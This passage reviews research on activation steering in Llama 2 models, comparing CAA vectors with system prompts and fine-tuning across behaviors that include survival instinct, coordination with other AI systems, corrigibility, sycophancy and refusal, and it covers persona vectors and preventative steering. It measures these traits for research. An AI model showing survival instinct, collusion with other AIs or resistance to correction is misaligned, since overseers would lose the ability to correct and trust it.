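Panickssery and colleagues tested their CAA vectors together with system prompts on Llama 2 13B Chat. For each of seven behaviors, they wrote one prompt asking for the behavior and one asking for its opposite. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behavior, on 50 multiple-choice questions, for the encouraging prompt and a steering strength of 1.

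Whether two effects add up depends on the scale used to measure them. From a baseline probability of 0.57, the corrigibility vector alone adds 0.26 and the prompt alone adds 0.22. Adding both gains to the baseline would give 1.05, but a probability can't exceed 1. Log odds have no upper limit, so the fifth column shows what the combination would score if the two gains in log odds added up.

| Behavior | No control | Vector | Prompt | Both, if log odds add up | Both, measured |
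|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AI systems | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Myopia | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

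On the first five behaviors, combining the prompt and the vector beat the better of the two alone by 0.09 to 0.15. The sum of their separate effects predicts the combined result to within 0.01 on three of the five, and the combination did better than the sum on hallucination and myopia. The hallucination prompt had no useful effect alone, but the vector worked better with it. The close agreement between the sum and the combined result is partly luck, because the fifth column uses averages that hide differences between questions. Still, it fits the idea of Bigelow and colleagues that steering and the prompt contribute separately to the log odds.

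On refusal, the vector and the prompt each raised the probability when used alone, but adding the vector to the prompt lowered it from 0.95 to 0.92. The sycophancy vector lowered the model's score both with and without a prompt.

The vector's effect was less predictable when the prompt asked for the opposite behavior. It still raised survival instinct from 0.26 to 0.54 and hallucination from 0.47 to 0.68, about as much as without a prompt. But it raised corrigibility only from 0.53 to 0.59, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 without a prompt.

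Panickssery and colleagues tried several system prompts and acknowledge that a longer search might have found better ones. They also chose the steering layer by its effect on the test questions, which favors the steering vector. A better prompt would probably shrink the gain from steering for behaviors whose probability is already near 1. Adding the ITI edit to a few-shot prompt also brought little or no gain.

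### Adding a vector to a fine-tuned model

In a second experiment, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to choose the answer that shows a behavior, then steered the fine-tuned model. The next table gives GPT-4's ratings of answers to open-ended questions. The scale is supposed to run from 1 to 10, but the averages go down to 0.

| Behavior | No control | Vector | Fine-tuning | Both |
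|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AI systems | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Myopia | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

Fine-tuning alone had a stronger effect than the vector on five behaviors. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model strengthened the effect for corrigibility, hallucination and myopia. The myopia vector added 2.66 points to the fine-tuned model's rating and 2.73 to the original model's, so the effects of steering and fine-tuning were almost exactly additive. The corrigibility vector added 0.79 to the fine-tuned model's rating, less than half of its effect on the original. For survival instinct, fine-tuning had already brought the rating close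 to the top of the scale, and the vector did not raise it further.

The two methods interfered again on refusal. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model lowered its rating from 5.34 to 4.42, below that of the untouched model. The vector did nothing for refusal on the original model either, so it may simply have been a poor vector for open-ended questions.

Fine-tuning the model on multiple-choice letters to make it more sycophantic instead removed all sycophancy from its open-ended answers. The steering vector raised sycophancy in the original model but had no effect after this fine-tuning.

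Steering can also undo fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned a model to avoid myopia, and the myopia vector then raised its rating from 0.92 to 6.00, higher than the original model reached with the vector. But when they fine-tuned a model against survival instinct, its rating was 0.00 with or without the vector.

Panickssery and colleagues did not tune the learning rate or length of training, and they say that better fine-tuning would leave less for the vector to add. They measured side effects on MMLU only for the vectors alone, so the side effects of the combinations are unknown. With the vectors alone, at a strength of 1 in either direction, the average probability of the right answer out of two stayed between 0.57 and 0.65, compared with 0.63 without steering.

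### Vectors made from instructions

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) ran a model on requests with and without an instruction, such as one about the format or length of the answer, and used the difference between the activations as a steering vector. Adding the vector made models follow the instruction when the prompt left it out, and follow it more often when the prompt contained it.

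Adding a fixed vector to an instruction that already works could easily overshoot. As Heyman and Vandeputte describe it, the method avoids this by choosing the strength separately for each token, so that every steered activation ends up at the same position along the vector. For a vector v of length one and a target position t, the edit is

h → h + (t − h·v) v

Steering that sets an activation's component along v = (1, 0) to t = 5 moves (2, 3) by 3, to (5, 3). If the prompt has already moved the activation to (4.5, 3), steering adds only 0.5. The effects of the two methods therefore don't add, and steering helps mainly where the prompt has had too little effect. Heyman and Vandeputte object that a prompt does not move all tokens to the same value along v.

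### Steering during training

A vector can also be useful during fine-tuning. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for traits such as sycophancy from descriptions of the traits. Lu and colleagues report that these vectors can detect character changes caused by fine-tuning, and that Chen and colleagues proposed preventing such changes by steering during training.

*Persona Vectors* describes preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Suppose a set of useful training answers also flatters the user, and a shift of 3 along the sycophancy direction would make those answers more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until they produce that shift. If the training code adds the shift instead, changing the weights to produce it no longer lowers the loss. After training, the developer removes the vector, and the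 model should keep what it learned from the useful content without the flattery. It then runs like any other fine-tuned model, so running it doesn't require access to activations. For steering at run time, Heyman and Vandeputte list *Persona Vectors* among the studies in which activation steering struggled to outperform prompting.

In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) used training for the reverse purpose, to make the model tolerate a vector that stays in use afterward. During fine-tuning, the model answers harmless requests with the vector switched on, and the loss measures how far its next-token probabilities are from those of the original model without the vector. Lowering this loss reduces the vector's effect on harmless requests. The training data contain no harmful requests, so the vector should keep most of its effect on those.

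This resembles the conditional steering of Lee and colleagues, except that fine-tuning teaches the model when to respond to the vector, so no separate check is needed. It also has the drawbacks of both fine-tuning and steering. Whether the vector is worth keeping depends on how well fine-tuning alone would have worked, for example on the same harmless requests plus examples of refused harmful ones.
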